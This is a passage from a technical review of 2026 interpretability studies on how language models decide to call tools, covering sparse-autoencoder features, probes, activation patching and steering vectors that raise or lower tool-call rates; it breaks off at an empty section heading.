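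Tatsat and Shater ask readers to treat the ablation as "evidence about the monitoring mechanism, not as full causal mediation" of the model's decision, and they leave interventions during generation to future work. A direct test would remove the same ten features from GPT-OSS while it generates a reply, count the tool calls, and repeat this with ten random features. The probe result may not predict the outcome, since Tiwari and colleagues found that the features that moved their probe most had the weaker effect on the model.

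### What activates a feature and what it does to the output

A feature label such as "numbers and numerical data" describes the input. Tatsat and Shater had a language model write such labels from the texts that most activated each feature. Liu and Deng (2026) argue in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that such descriptions are correlational, because they cannot specify what changes in the model's computation when the feature is on.

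Their alternative is to compare a feature's encoder weights, which determine when it activates, and its decoder weights, which determine what it writes, with the model's own vocabulary:

$$l_E = w_{\text{enc}} W_E^\top, \qquad l_U = \text{Norm}(w_{\text{dec}})\, W_U$$

$W_E$ holds the model's vectors for input tokens, and $W_U$ converts the residual stream into scores for output tokens. A high entry in $l_E$ marks a token that tends to activate the feature, and a high entry in $l_U$ marks a token that the feature makes more likely. In Llama 3.1 8B, early-layer features mostly align with input tokens and late-layer features with output tokens. This may matter for GPT-OSS because 13 of its 20 strongest tool-need features came from the last of the six layers that Tatsat and Shater examined.

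Liu and Deng also tested how features affect the model's output. They took features whose top output tokens formed a coherent group, set each feature to zero, and measured the change in the logit of its most associated token. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 logits, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features of similar size. But only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma 2 models they tested had such a coherent group, which leaves many features with no obvious description in terms of output tokens.

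*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to write and test separate descriptions of what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. To test the input description, the agent checks whether the feature activates on texts that fit the description and stays inactive on similar texts that do not. To test the output description, it amplifies the feature and looks at which tokens become more likely. Of 250 features in Gemma 2 2B, 215 passed both tests, and for 70.7% of those 215 the two descriptions had different meanings.

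In most of these cases the meanings were related. For example, one feature activates on words about tourism and promotes place names such as Malibu and Puglia. In 7% of the 215, Liu and colleagues found no connection, as with a feature that activates on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". In the remaining 29%, the two descriptions matched. The researchers sorted the features with the help of a language model and reviewed its decisions, so the shares depend partly on judgement.

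The same could be true of features linked to tools. One that activates on numbers might promote more digits, a unit of measurement or the marker that opens a tool call. Gong and colleagues found a feature in layer 34 of Qwen3-8B that promotes this marker but activates most strongly at the boundaries of tool descriptions in the prompt. A researcher who looked only at its inputs would probably label it a formatting feature. On prompts that asked the model to discuss code, Gong and colleagues set this feature to the value it had on matching prompts that asked for code. The model then opened a tool call on 37.0% of the prompts, compared with 6.5% when they did the same with a comparison feature. The feature responds to a call state that forms ten layers earlier, so it is partly a by-product of the decision, but it also helps carry out the decision.

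An input label can also be too broad, because a feature's strongest examples show where it activates but not where it fails to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model a feature's examples, asked it for new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the feature. They studied an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. In a blind comparison, human raters judged 79% of the texts that did not activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of real examples.

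Most features did much better than this, and average sensitivity was 0.85 to 0.87 across autoencoders of that size. In autoencoders with about 65,000 features it was 0.92 to 0.94, so a larger dictionary makes this problem worse. Tian and colleagues could test only fairly common features, and their filters left 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled, so the sensitivity of rare features is unknown. An auditor therefore can't conclude from an inactive "numbers" feature that a request contains no numbers. If the feature is off for some requests with numbers, deleting it has no effect on those requests, so the test can miss numbers influencing the call through other features.

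### A ladder of evidence

The table below orders the evidence from correlation to a tested mechanism. It adapts four contrasts that Sion proposes for a related problem but has not validated as a diagnostic test.

| Evidence | What the researcher finds | What it licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The feature predicts calls on new requests | The activations carry information about the call, and the feature can serve as a warning on similar requests |
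| Controlled prediction | The feature still predicts calls when the topic and wording are matched, and does better than a classifier that has only the text | The simpler explanations tested do not account for the signal |
| Removal | Deleting the feature from the running model changes more calls than deleting a comparable feature | In this setting, those calls depended on the feature |
| Restoration | Adding the feature produces calls where there were none, more often than a control does | In this setting, the feature is enough to produce a call |
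| Tested mechanism | Interventions confirm the steps from the request to the feature and from the feature to the call, and the account predicts results on new prompts | The feature has a known role in this decision, for the kinds of prompt tested |

The order reflects how strongly each kind of evidence supports a causal claim, but a feature can fail a weaker test and still pass a stronger one. Feature H in the invented example fails the prediction test but would pass the removal test. Removing a feature can also cause tool calls, if the feature normally prevents them.

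Tatsat and Shater's evidence is only predictive. Their comparison of sparse features with raw activations doesn't strengthen it, because both could be tracking the text. Wu and colleagues came closer to controlled prediction in their airline test. All the tools in that test share one topic, and a classifier still predicted the upcoming call better than shuffled-label and noise controls. But neither control used the text of the conversation, so the classifier may have been tracking its wording.

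Gong and colleagues have evidence for both removal and restoration, and come closest to a tested mechanism. They traced a path from features that respond to verbs such as "discuss", through the call direction, to the late feature that promotes the marker. They then changed the model at several points on this path and counted the resulting calls. They say they cannot yet explain in detail how the model combines the scaffold with the request to produce the call direction. Their analysis also rests mainly on coding prompts that they selected because changing one verb switched the model between calling a tool and replying in text. The call direction also works on other kinds of request, but they caution that it may form differently there.

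## Can changing activations decide whether the agent calls a tool?

Whether to call a tool is the easiest of the three choices in a tool call to test by intervention, because in many models a single marker token determines it. In each of four papers from 2026, adding a direction to a model's activations could make it call tools either more or less often. Their results conflict on whether one direction works for every tool and whether the extra calls occur when the agent needs them.

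### One verb and one direction

Gong and colleagues built the most tightly controlled comparison. They took programming tasks from four public benchmarks, gave Qwen3-8B one tool that writes a file, and opened each request with one of five verbs that ask for action (add, build, complete, save, write) or one of five that ask for comment (discuss, explore, inspect, review, study). They kept 500 pairs of prompts in which the model opened a tool call for the action verb and replied in text for the comment verb. They used 300 pairs to estimate the direction and 200 to test it. Because they selected the pairs this way, the starting tool-call rates of 100% for action verbs and 0% for comment verbs don't show how often the verb alone determines whether the model calls a tool in ordinary coding requests.

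Patching activations from the "write" run into the "discuss" run, one layer at a time, showed where the verb takes effect. Patching at the verb had an effect in early layers, while in later layers the effect came from patching at the last prompt token. At layer 24 of 36, patching the last token's activation made the marker the top prediction on all 200 test prompts that asked for comment.

A copied activation contains everything the model has computed at that position, so this result doesn't show which part matters. The call direction, $\mu_\Delta$, is an average over the 300 pairs, so it leaves out most of what is specific to any one prompt. Adding it at layer 24 raised the call rate on "discuss" prompts from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate on "write" prompts from 100% to 0%.

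The effect of steering depends on the layer. In a separate test on 300 other pairs, with a new direction for each layer, adding the direction at layer 22 produced a call on 82.0% of prompts, and after subtracting it the model still made a call on 45.7%. At layers 23, 24 and 25, adding the direction produced a call on every prompt. Subtracting it left calls on 12.0% of prompts at layer 23 and on none at layers 24 and 25. Random directions produced calls on at most 0.3% of prompts at layers 22, 23 and 25, but on 18.7% at layer 24. Gong and colleagues seem to have drawn only one random direction per layer, so the 18.7% may be due to chance.

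### The sufficiency and necessity scores

Gong and colleagues also measure how much of the normal gap between the two kinds of prompt the direction accounts for. Let $\bar z^{\,c}$ be the marker's average logit on "write" prompts and $\bar z^{\,*}$ its average on "discuss" prompts. The superscripts $*+\mu$ and $c-\mu$ stand for the same prompts after adding or subtracting the direction:

$$\text{Suff} = \frac{\bar z^{\,*+\mu} - \bar z^{\,*}}{\bar z^{\,c} - \bar z^{\,*}}, \qquad \text{Necc} = \frac{\bar z^{\,c} - \bar z^{\,c-\mu}}{\bar z^{\,c} - \bar z^{\,*}}$$

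Adding the direction raised the logit on "discuss" prompts from 25.11 to 32.50. Subtracting it lowered the logit on "write" prompts from 32.28 to 24.80. So

$$\text{Suff} = \frac{32.50 - 25.11}{32.28 - 25.11} = \frac{7.39}{7.17} \approx 1.03, \qquad \text{Necc} = \frac{32.28 - 24.80}{32.28 - 25.11} = \frac{7.48}{7.17} \approx 1.04$$

A score of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and a score of 1 means it closed the whole gap. Both interventions scored slightly above 1.

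Scores near 1 are partly expected, because adding the average difference moves the average "discuss" activation onto the average "write" activation. If the marker's logit depended only on that vector, and linearly, both scores would be about 1. The result is still informative because the model opens a call even though the word "discuss" remains in the prompt, where later attention heads can read it. Little further information about the verb seems to reach the output after layer 24.

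"Necessity" is a strong word for the second score, because subtracting a fixed vector doesn't test whether the model could call a tool some other way if that component were missing. Gong and colleagues also look only at the first token of the reply, so they don't check whether the call that follows names a suitable tool or has valid arguments.

### Other tools, other wordings and other models

A direction from coding prompts might represent only the difference between writing code and talking about it. Gong and colleagues tested this with a web search tool, a read-only SQL tool and an email tool, using 100 new prompt pairs for each and verbs such as "retrieve", "execute" and "dispatch". They kept the coding direction but rescaled it to match the typical gap between call and no-call prompts in each new domain, measured on separate examples. In all three domains, adding the direction produced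 the marker on every prompt, and subtracting it removed the marker from every prompt. A random direction of the same length changed no decisions. The direction is therefore not specific to code. However, the new prompts keep the same scaffold and still differ only in their opening verb, so they test the same kind of contrast on new subjects.

Requests that only imply a need for a tool, without a verb that asks for one, are a harder test. Gong and colleagues wrote 600 such requests, including questions that begin "Is it true that", and selected 160 on which Qwen3-8B opened a tool call. Subtracting the direction stopped 93.1% of these calls. Subtracting 1.5 times the direction stopped all of them, while subtracting a random direction of that length stopped 16.2%. Gong and colleagues did not test whether adding the direction produces calls on the requests that had received a text reply.

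They repeated these tests on six more models, estimating a new direction for each. For two of them, Qwen3.5-4B and Mistral-Small, the pairs came from customer-service conversations instead of coding tasks. In the table, "new domains" is the average success rate of adding and subtracting the direction on search, SQL and email. The last three columns give the share of verb-free calls that each subtraction stopped.

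| Model | Layer | Suff. | Necc. | New domains | Verb-free, 1× | Verb-free, 1.5× | Random, 1.5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26 of 36 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 87.7% | 100% | 100% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 of 36 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 100% | 93.1% | 100% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34 of 40 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31 of 32 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 91.1% | 100% | 100% | 33.9% |
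| Qwen3.5-9B | 31 of 32 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 25 of 40 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.4% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 35 of 40 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 43.0% | 35.5% | 88.5% | 27.5% |

Granite is the clear exception. Its direction worked less than half the time in the new domains and stopped only about a third of the verb-free calls at normal strength. Since a push 1.5 times as strong stopped 88.5%, the direction probably points the right way but has a weaker effect per unit of length. A large push in a random direction stopped 27.5%.

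The random controls also make some of the perfect scores less convincing. On Qwen3.5-9B, a random direction stopped 73.8% of the verb-free calls, so most of the 100% could come from any large disturbance. On Mistral-Small, the same control stopped only 5.4%, so the result there is convincing. Gong and colleagues give no confidence intervals and report no random control for the verb-free test at normal strength.

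In the two Qwen3.5 models, copying the whole activation at layer 31 restores the call on 99% and 100% of prompts. Gong and colleagues count layers from zero, so layer 31 of 32 is the last. With one layer left to run, copying the activation would probably restore the call regardless of where the model had made the decision. The test finds a place where a researcher can overwrite the decision, which may be far from where the model makes it.

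### Raising and lowering the call rate

Chen and colleagues, in their paper on tunable call rates, wanted a control that an operator could adjust while the agent runs, and they extracted the direction without labels or matched prompts. They gave Qwen3-4B a web search tool, a calculator and a Python tool. They drew questions from PopQA (factual questions about famous and obscure subjects), GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), and tasks on sorting words and working out dates. They ranked the questions in each of these three groups by the probability of the tool-call marker, and derived the call direction from the top and bottom tenths. Because the ranking uses the model's own probabilities, the direction represents what inclines this model to call a tool, whether or not the call would help.

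They then steered with this direction at layer 22, at several strengths $\alpha$, and let the model write full replies to 600 questions. Without steering, the model called a tool on 7% of the questions. It called one on 82% at $\alpha = +2$ and on none at $\alpha = -2$. The extra calls mostly went to the tool that suited the task. All calls on PopQA questions went to search, 99% of those on maths problems went to the calculator, and 90% of those on the word and date tasks went to Python. In four other models, which called a tool on up to 83% of questions without steering, $\alpha = -2$ also stopped every call, and $\alpha = +2$ produced a call on every question.

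Steering is useful only up to a certain strength. In tests with one tool at a time, when Chen and colleagues raised $\alpha$ to $+3$, the model began to write malformed calls in the setting where it was already most inclined to use the tool. On Gemma 4 E4B and GPT-OSS 20B, strong steering led to calls to tools not on the list. The effect of increasing the strength also depends on the layer. In layers 21 to 24 of Qwen3-4B, stronger steering always had a larger effect. At layer 27, $\alpha = -2$ lowered the log-probability of the marker by 11.6, but $\alpha = -4$ lowered it by only 3.9.

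To test whether more calls improve the answers, Chen and colleagues connected the search tool to the live web and asked 200 questions from the least popular tenth of PopQA. Qwen3-4B answered 29% correctly without searching. With steering, it made about 1.1 searches per question and answered 56% correctly. In the comparison across models, accuracy rose from 18–34% to 44–52%. Chen and colleagues do not explain why the 56% for Qwen3-4B falls outside that range.

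With steering, the model averaged 1.1 searches per question, which amounts to searching for nearly everything. That is a good policy on questions chosen for their obscurity, but a rule that always searched might have done as well. Chen and colleagues also tried a system prompt that encourages the model to check facts by searching. Steering and this prompt together reached 58%, but Chen and colleagues give no figure for the prompt alone, so it is unclear how much steering adds to it. They also report no random control, so it is unclear how much of the change in call rate any change to the activations of that size would have caused.

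### Holding the activation at a fixed value

Steering shifts every question by the same amount. Chen and colleagues also tried clamping, which gives every question the same amount of the direction:

$$h' = h + (c - h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

They measured $h \cdot \hat v$ over the evaluation questions without any intervention, then set the target $c$ at the average or a number of standard deviations above or below it. On Gemma 4 E4B, the call rate rose from 1% at two standard deviations below the average to 61% at the average and 100% at two above. On Qwen3-4B, it rose only from 1% to 16%, even at three standard deviations above the average, whereas steering had reached 82%.

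Chen and colleagues suggest that clamping erases useful variation between questions, while steering preserves it. The two interventions may also differ in strength. At $\alpha = +2$, steering moves an activation by twice the gap between the most and least call-prone questions, which could well be more than three standard deviations. Comparing the interventions at the same strength would separate these explanations.

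Ablating the call direction, which sets it to zero, raised the call rate from 5% to 11% on Qwen3-4B and from 37% to 90% on Gemma, because the average amount of the direction is negative in both models. Setting it to zero therefore moves the activation towards a call, by 2.1 standard deviations on Qwen3-4B and 1.3 on Gemma. The call rates after ablation fit the clamping results at those values. An auditor who knew only that calls increased after ablation might mistakenly conclude that the feature suppresses calls.

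The ablation on Gemma also nearly eliminated the difference in search rates between obscure and popular subjects. Unsteered, the model searched on 95% of questions about obscure subjects and 69% of questions about popular ones. After ablation, the rates were 99% and 97%. This suggests that the direction contains part of the signal Gemma uses to distinguish questions it can answer from memory, although popularity is only a rough proxy for what the model knows.

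### Steering at a heading

An earlier paper by the same group, *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026), steers in a different place. The researchers told models to start each step with three hash signs and a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code", "Search" or "AskUser". The model then chooses whether to use a tool when it reaches the hash signs, just before it writes the heading's name, and the researchers steer only there.

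For each tool, they averaged the activation at "Reasoning" headings and subtracted the average at that tool's headings, using 60 example solutions that GPT-4o wrote. The resulting vector points away from the tool, so adding it suppresses calls. They tested five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on maths problems, questions that need current information, and vague requests that require asking the user a question. For the first two tasks, the table shows the average number of calls per question and the accuracy before and after adding the vector.

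| Model | Maths: calls | Maths: accuracy | Current facts: calls | Current facts: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 → 0.56 | 13.3% → 11.8% | 1.67 → 1.12 | 49% → 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93 → 0.35 | 51.0% → 48.3% | 2.05 → 1.50 | 56% → 45% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 2.35 → 0.52 | 46.0% → 43.5% | 1.19 → 1.20 | 59% → 47% |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 1.55 → 0.13 | 76.0% → 65.4% | 1.73 → 1.48 | 62% → 49% |
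| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53 → 0.82 | 67.5% → 63.2% | 2.08 → 1.90 | 63% → 49% |

On maths, the models lost most of their calls, but all except Mistral-Small lost at most about four points of accuracy, so many of those calls were unnecessary. On current facts, some of the loss in accuracy probably comes from disturbing the activations, although Chen and colleagues attribute it to missing searches. Mistral-Nemo searched as often as before and still lost 12 points. Ablating the vector instead made every model search more than it had without intervention, yet accuracy on current facts still fell by 9 to 15 points.

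Chen and colleagues also checked whether the vector suppresses tool use or only the word "Code". On Llama-3.1-8B, the vector removed 93% of calls under the original format and 70% when they renamed the heading to "Action_B". It still removed 64% when the model had to write its actions as JSON, with no headings. A vector extracted from the JSON format removed only 15.5% of calls under headings. A vector's effect therefore depends partly on the format it was extracted from, which matters for an operator who changes a scaffold.

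The paper's comparison of extraction methods on Llama-3.1-70B extends the earlier finding that a direction can be a good predictor without being effective for steering. A trained probe separated "Code" headings from "Reasoning" headings perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, against 0.945 for the difference of averages. But the model still made 1.24 calls per maths problem when steered with the probe's direction, compared with 0.24 for the difference of averages and 1.68 for a random direction of the same length. The paper gives no unsteered rate for this test. The same model made 3.53 calls per problem in the main experiment, so even the random direction may have stopped some calls.

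### Steering only when a probe agrees

In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a probe at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-1.5B separated requests that need a tool from requests that don't with an AUROC of 0.9996, but the model opened a call on only 11.5% of the requests that needed a tool. They had sorted public questions into the two groups with filtering rules, so the probe may partly detect traces of those rules. Still, the model clearly fails to act on a distinction that its activations contain.

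Their method combines steering with classifiers. One classifier, the router, assigns the request to maths, code, search or translation. A probe for that domain then estimates the probability $p$ that the request needs a tool, and a gate turns it into a sign:

$$\text{Gate} = \begin{cases} +1 & p > \tau \\ -1 & p < 1 - \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad h' = h + \text{Gate} \cdot \alpha\,(\hat v_{\text{domain}} + \beta\, \hat v_{\text{global}})$$

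Each vector is the difference between the average activations for requests that need a tool and for requests that don't, scaled to length 1. One vector is computed from requests within the domain and the other from requests across all domains. The method adds their weighted sum once, at the last prompt token. Wang and colleagues describe the method as training-free, which is true of the language model and the vectors, but they fit the router and the probes on labelled examples.

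With $\alpha = 4$, the model called a tool on 35.4% of the requests that needed one, up from 11.5%, and on 5.2% of those that didn't, down from 14.6%. The F1 score, which combines the accuracy of the calls with the share of needed calls made, rose from 0.18 to 0.50. Wang and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method. Their rates and call counts are consistent with a test set of 96 requests that need a tool and 96 that don't, so the results are easier to compare as counts.

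| Version | Calls on the 96 requests that need a tool | Calls on the 96 that don't |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 14 |
| Full method | 34 | 5 |
| True domain label instead of the router | 34 | 1 |
| Global vector only | 38 | 8 |
| Mismatched domain vector | 41 | 11 |
| Domain vector only | 12 | 21 |
| No gate | 35 | 48 |
| Random direction | 10 | 8 |

Without the gate, the vector produced more unneeded calls than needed ones, so it is the probe that distinguishes requests that need a tool call from those that don't. The evidence for domain vectors is weak, since using the global vector alone or a mismatched domain vector gave higher F1 scores (0.54 and 0.55) than the full method, though the differences amount to a few requests.

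Even with an almost perfect probe, the full method missed 62 of the 96 needed calls. Software could instead write the marker whenever the probe fires, but Wang and colleagues do not compare their method with this simpler option. Steering also depends on the model's existing skill. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model never called a tool, with or without steering. On the 7-billion-parameter version, steering raised F1 from 0.38 to 0.64.

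### Where the four methods disagree

Papers disagree most sharply about whether one direction works for every tool. Gong and colleagues and the call-rate paper both find that it largely does. In the call-rate paper, Chen and colleagues tested the direction on six tools they had not used to extract it, including translation, weather and email. At $\alpha = -2$, it lowered the log-probability of a call by 20 to 27, and for five of the six tools it had a larger effect than a vector made for that tool. They tested only suppression on these tools. The heading paper concludes instead that different tools have largely distinct representations.

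The evidence in the heading paper doesn't fully support that conclusion. Chen and colleagues took the largest tenth of the entries in each tool's vector and measured the overlap between pairs of tools, dividing the number of shared entries by the number that appear in either set. The overlap was 0.11 to 0.23, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Some of that similarity is built in, because all the vectors start from activations at "Reasoning" headings. Geometry alone can't settle how specific the vectors are to each tool, but behavioural tests, including Wang and colleagues' tests with mismatched vectors, suggest a large shared component with smaller parts specific to each tool.

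Findings also conflict on which requests get the extra calls. In the call-rate paper, Chen and colleagues report that new calls concentrate on obscure questions that Qwen3-4B can't answer from memory. Wang and colleagues found that, without a gate, steering raised unneeded calls from 14 to 48 of 96. The two studies used different models and defined need differently. But the selectivity that Chen and colleagues report can hold only at moderate steering strengths, since at $\alpha = +2$ four of the five models called a tool on every question, including grade-school arithmetic.

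The papers also disagree on whether steering preserves tool selection. On Qwen3-4B, at least 90% of the calls that steering added went to the natural tool. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the share of calls that named a tool allowed for the domain fell from 96% without steering to 74% with the full method. Their model is smaller, and the size of the drop is uncertain because the model made only 25 calls without steering and 39 with it. The experiments of Gong and colleagues can't resolve this because they stop at the marker, before the model names a tool.

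## Do sparse learned features work better than plain directions?

Each steering vector in the four papers above is a difference between average activations. A sparse autoencoder instead splits an activation into thousands of learned units, and a researcher can pick the few that matter for a tool call. Two studies from 2026 did this. Only one compared the result with a plain direction, and the difference was small.

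### Features for calling and features for asking

Shi and colleagues studied over-calling in six models: Qwen3.5 (4 and 9 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion), and Ministral 3 (3 and 8 billion). They used the When2Call benchmark, which mixes requests that need a tool with requests that lack required information. The models called a tool on 92% to 99% of the requests that needed one, but asked for missing information on only 2% to 42% of the requests that lacked it.

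For each model, they trained one sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at a middle-to-late layer, such as layer 25 of 32 in the Qwen models. They first used about 50 million tokens of web text, then about 10 million tokens from the When2Call training split so that the units would adapt to prompts with tools.

To find the relevant units, they ran each model on 3,652 When2Call prompts and had another language model classify the replies. They kept the tool calls and the requests for information, and dropped direct answers and refusals. They then ranked every unit $j$ in two ways, by its AUROC and by the gap between its average activation in the two groups:

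$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\text{call}}[z_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{no call}}[z_j]$$

The gap is the difference of averages that defines a call direction, computed separately for each unit. A unit that activates very strongly on only a few prompts can have a large gap but a poor AUROC, so they kept only units that ranked near the top on both measures. They found the no-call features by swapping the two groups.

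Shi and colleagues found that a probe on about five sparse features predicted the model's decision nearly as well as a probe on the whole activation, while probes on randomly chosen units did little better than guessing. Tatsat and Shater's sparse features, by contrast, fell short of raw activations even with hundreds of units. Shi and colleagues had an easier task, because they predicted what the model does rather than what the request needs, and their autoencoders had trained on the same benchmark. They also seem to have ranked the features on the same responses they later used to test the probes, which favours the selected units. Reducing thousands of numbers to five still makes a decision easier to inspect. A call direction reduces them to one, but Shi and colleagues do not report how well a single direction would have predicted the decision.

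### A built-in preference for calling?

Shi and colleagues wanted to know why the models over-call. They averaged the activations of the call features and of the no-call features, usually 25 of each, and took the difference, which they call the margin:

$$m = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}} z_j - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}} z_j$$

They then fitted a curve that gives the probability of a call at each margin:

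$$P(\text{call} \mid m) = \sigma(\beta m + \beta_0)$$

If only the balance between the two groups mattered, $\beta_0$ would be zero and a margin of zero would give a 50% chance of a call. Shi and colleagues hypothesise that $\beta_0$ is positive, so that the model leans towards calling even when the two groups are equally active. To cancel this lean, they shift every margin by

$$\delta = -\frac{\beta_0}{\beta}$$

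Suppose $\beta = 2$ and $\beta_0 = 1$. When the call and no-call features are balanced ($m = 0$), the probability of a call is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. The model is equally likely to call or not at $m = -0.5$, where the no-call features are ahead by half a unit. The correction is $\delta = -0.5$, a push towards no call. It changes the log-odds to $2(m - 0.5) + 1 = 2m$, which removes the offset. A request with $m = -0.2$ goes from a 65% chance of a call to 40%, while a request with $m = 1.5$ only goes from 98% to 95%.

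The push itself is a steering vector built from the decoder directions $d_j$ of the top $r$ features on each side:

$$v = \alpha\, r\, \delta \sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}} \omega_j d_j \;+\; (1-\alpha)\, r\,(-\delta) \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}} \omega_j d_j$$

The weights $\omega_j$ add up to 1 on each side and are larger for features with larger gaps. With $\alpha = 0.8$, four fifths of the shift comes from lowering the call features and one fifth from raising the no-call features. In the example, the average call feature should fall by 0.4 and the average no-call feature should rise by 0.1, for a total shift of $-0.5$. These figures are approximate because they assume that adding a feature's direction raises only that feature, when in fact the directions overlap. The software adds the same vector $v$ at every token, just as it would add a call direction.

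### Gains and lost calls

The table shows accuracy before and after steering on When2Call, averaged over six choices of $r$ between 5 and 30.

| Model | Needed calls made | Missing information requested | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.0% → 91.8% | 37.8% → 51.1% | 69.8% → 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5% → 91.7% | 37.6% → 54.6% | 69.9% → 75.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 98.6% → 89.8% | 2.3% → 9.4% | 55.2% → 53.6% |
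| Gemma 3 4B | 99.2% → 99.2% | 5.6% → 5.6% | 57.1% → 57.0% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 91.7% → 86.7% | 34.7% → 45.9% | 66.0% → 68.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 92.0% → 89.9% | 41.7% → 45.8% | 69.3% → 70.1% |

No-call accuracy rose by 4 to 17 points on five of the six models. One of those five, Gemma 3 1B, lost more accuracy on needed calls than it gained on no-call cases, so overall accuracy improved on only four. Those four steered models still failed to ask for missing information about half the time.

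To see which valid calls steering cancelled, Shi and colleagues compared steered and unsteered replies to the 1,295 requests that need a tool. On the five models other than Gemma 3 1B, steering cancelled 4.3% of the calls. Of these 262 cancelled calls, 255 came from the half with the lower margins, where the model was already closer to not calling. The remaining calls had the right tool and arguments about as often as without steering. On Gemma 3 1B, even a reduced version of the steering with six features on each side cancelled 24% of the calls, and the share of remaining calls with the right tool and arguments fell from 25% to 4%.

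### Does the offset depend on how it is measured?

A positive $\beta_0$ need not mean that the model has a separate preference for calling. Suppose the no-call features always have an average activation of 0.5, whatever the request, because they respond partly to the tool descriptions in every prompt. Suppose also that the model ignores this constant part and has no preference of its own. Its log-odds of calling would be

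$$2\big(a_{\mathcal{C}} - (a_{\mathcal{N}} - 0.5)\big) = 2m + 1$$

where $a_{\mathcal{C}}$ and $a_{\mathcal{N}}$ are the two averages. This is exactly the curve from the worked example, and no amount of data on margins and decisions could tell the two explanations apart. The constant part is plausible, since in the two prompts that Shi and colleagues trace token by token, both groups of features are active on the tool descriptions. The scale of the features matters in a similar way. Shi and colleagues fix every decoder direction at length 1 so that activations are comparable, but a unit of activation in one feature may still affect the output more than a unit in another. They acknowledge that subtracting a constant from the margin would move the intercept. They keep zero as the reference point because that is where the two groups are equally active.

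In their robustness tests on Qwen3.5-4B, the probability of a call at balance ranged from 0.74 to 0.94 when they retrained the autoencoder at another layer, with a different number of active units or with another random seed. Across the six models, 34 of 36 such settings gave a positive offset. In the other two, both on Ministral models, the probability at balance was 0.42 and 0.43, a slight lean against calling. The estimate also depends on the number of features. On Gemma 3 4B, the probability at balance was 0.25 with five features on each side, 0.69 with ten and 0.99 with thirty. The model's replies were the same throughout, so only the measurement had changed. The sign of the offset is therefore fairly stable, but its size, which is used to calculate $\delta$, is not.

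The offset also partly reflects how often the model calls. The fit for Qwen3.5-4B used 1,889 calls and 419 requests for information. If the margin carried no information, the curve would be flat and the probability at balance would be 82%, the share of calls. With equal numbers of calls and non-calls, the intercept of the logistic regression would fall by roughly $\ln(1889/419) \approx 1.5$. This would lower $\beta_0$ from 2.1 to about 0.6 and the probability at balance from 0.89 to about 0.65. Some lean towards calling would remain, but most of the measured offset on this model could come from the mix of replies. Shi and colleagues used random features as a control for prediction. Fitting the offset on random features too would show how much of it any set of features would produce.

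The strongest evidence that the offset isn't the main cause of over-calling comes from Shi and colleagues' own test of reasoning. When Qwen3.5-4B wrote out its reasoning before deciding, it asked for missing information on 59% of the requests that lacked it, up from 36%, and made almost as many needed calls as before. This gain was larger than steering achieved on any model. But the probability of a call at balance rose slightly, from 0.89 to 0.93. Shi and colleagues conclude that reasoning strengthens the evidence for missing information without removing the bias. If so, a model can make far fewer false calls even when its offset remains.

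### Would any push towards no call have worked?

Shi and colleagues steered against the offset and treat the resulting drop in false calls as a causal test of their hypothesis. But a push towards no call should reduce false calls whether or not the offset is real. They found that false calls have lower margins than valid ones, so lowering every margin by the same amount will cancel more false calls than valid ones.

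Their controls only partly address this. They tried adding a sentence to the prompt telling the model to ask when details are missing, halving the activations of the call features, and multiplying those of the no-call features by 1.5. On a second benchmark, ACEBench, they also tried plain steering with the average activation difference between calls and requests for information. They took all directions and strengths from When2Call without adjustment. The table shows averages over the two Qwen and two Ministral models, with 100 requests per model. They left out the Gemma models, which called a tool on nearly every request.

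| Intervention | Overall accuracy | Needed calls made | Missing information requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 97.5% | 58.5% |
| Sentence in the prompt | 82.0% | 70.5% | 93.5% |
| Weaker call features | 81.0% | 94.0% | 68.0% |
| Stronger no-call features | 83.0% | 97.0% | 69.0% |
| Average difference | 82.8% | 96.5% | 69.0% |
| Correction for the offset | 83.8% | 96.0% | 71.5% |

The correction beat the plain average difference by one point, or 4 replies out of 400. The comparison isn't quite even, because the plain direction's strength was tuned for each model on When2Call, while the correction used one configuration for all four. Still, a difference of four replies is too small to show that sparse features steer better.

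It would help to test a random vector of the same length, which Shi and colleagues do not report doing, because such vectors stopped many calls on some of Gong and colleagues' models. It would also help to test a range of multiples of $\delta$, which Shi and colleagues do not report either. If the offset is what they say it is, accuracy should peak near the calculated strength, whereas if adding any vector helps, the best strength could be anywhere.

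### A gain from a lossy copy

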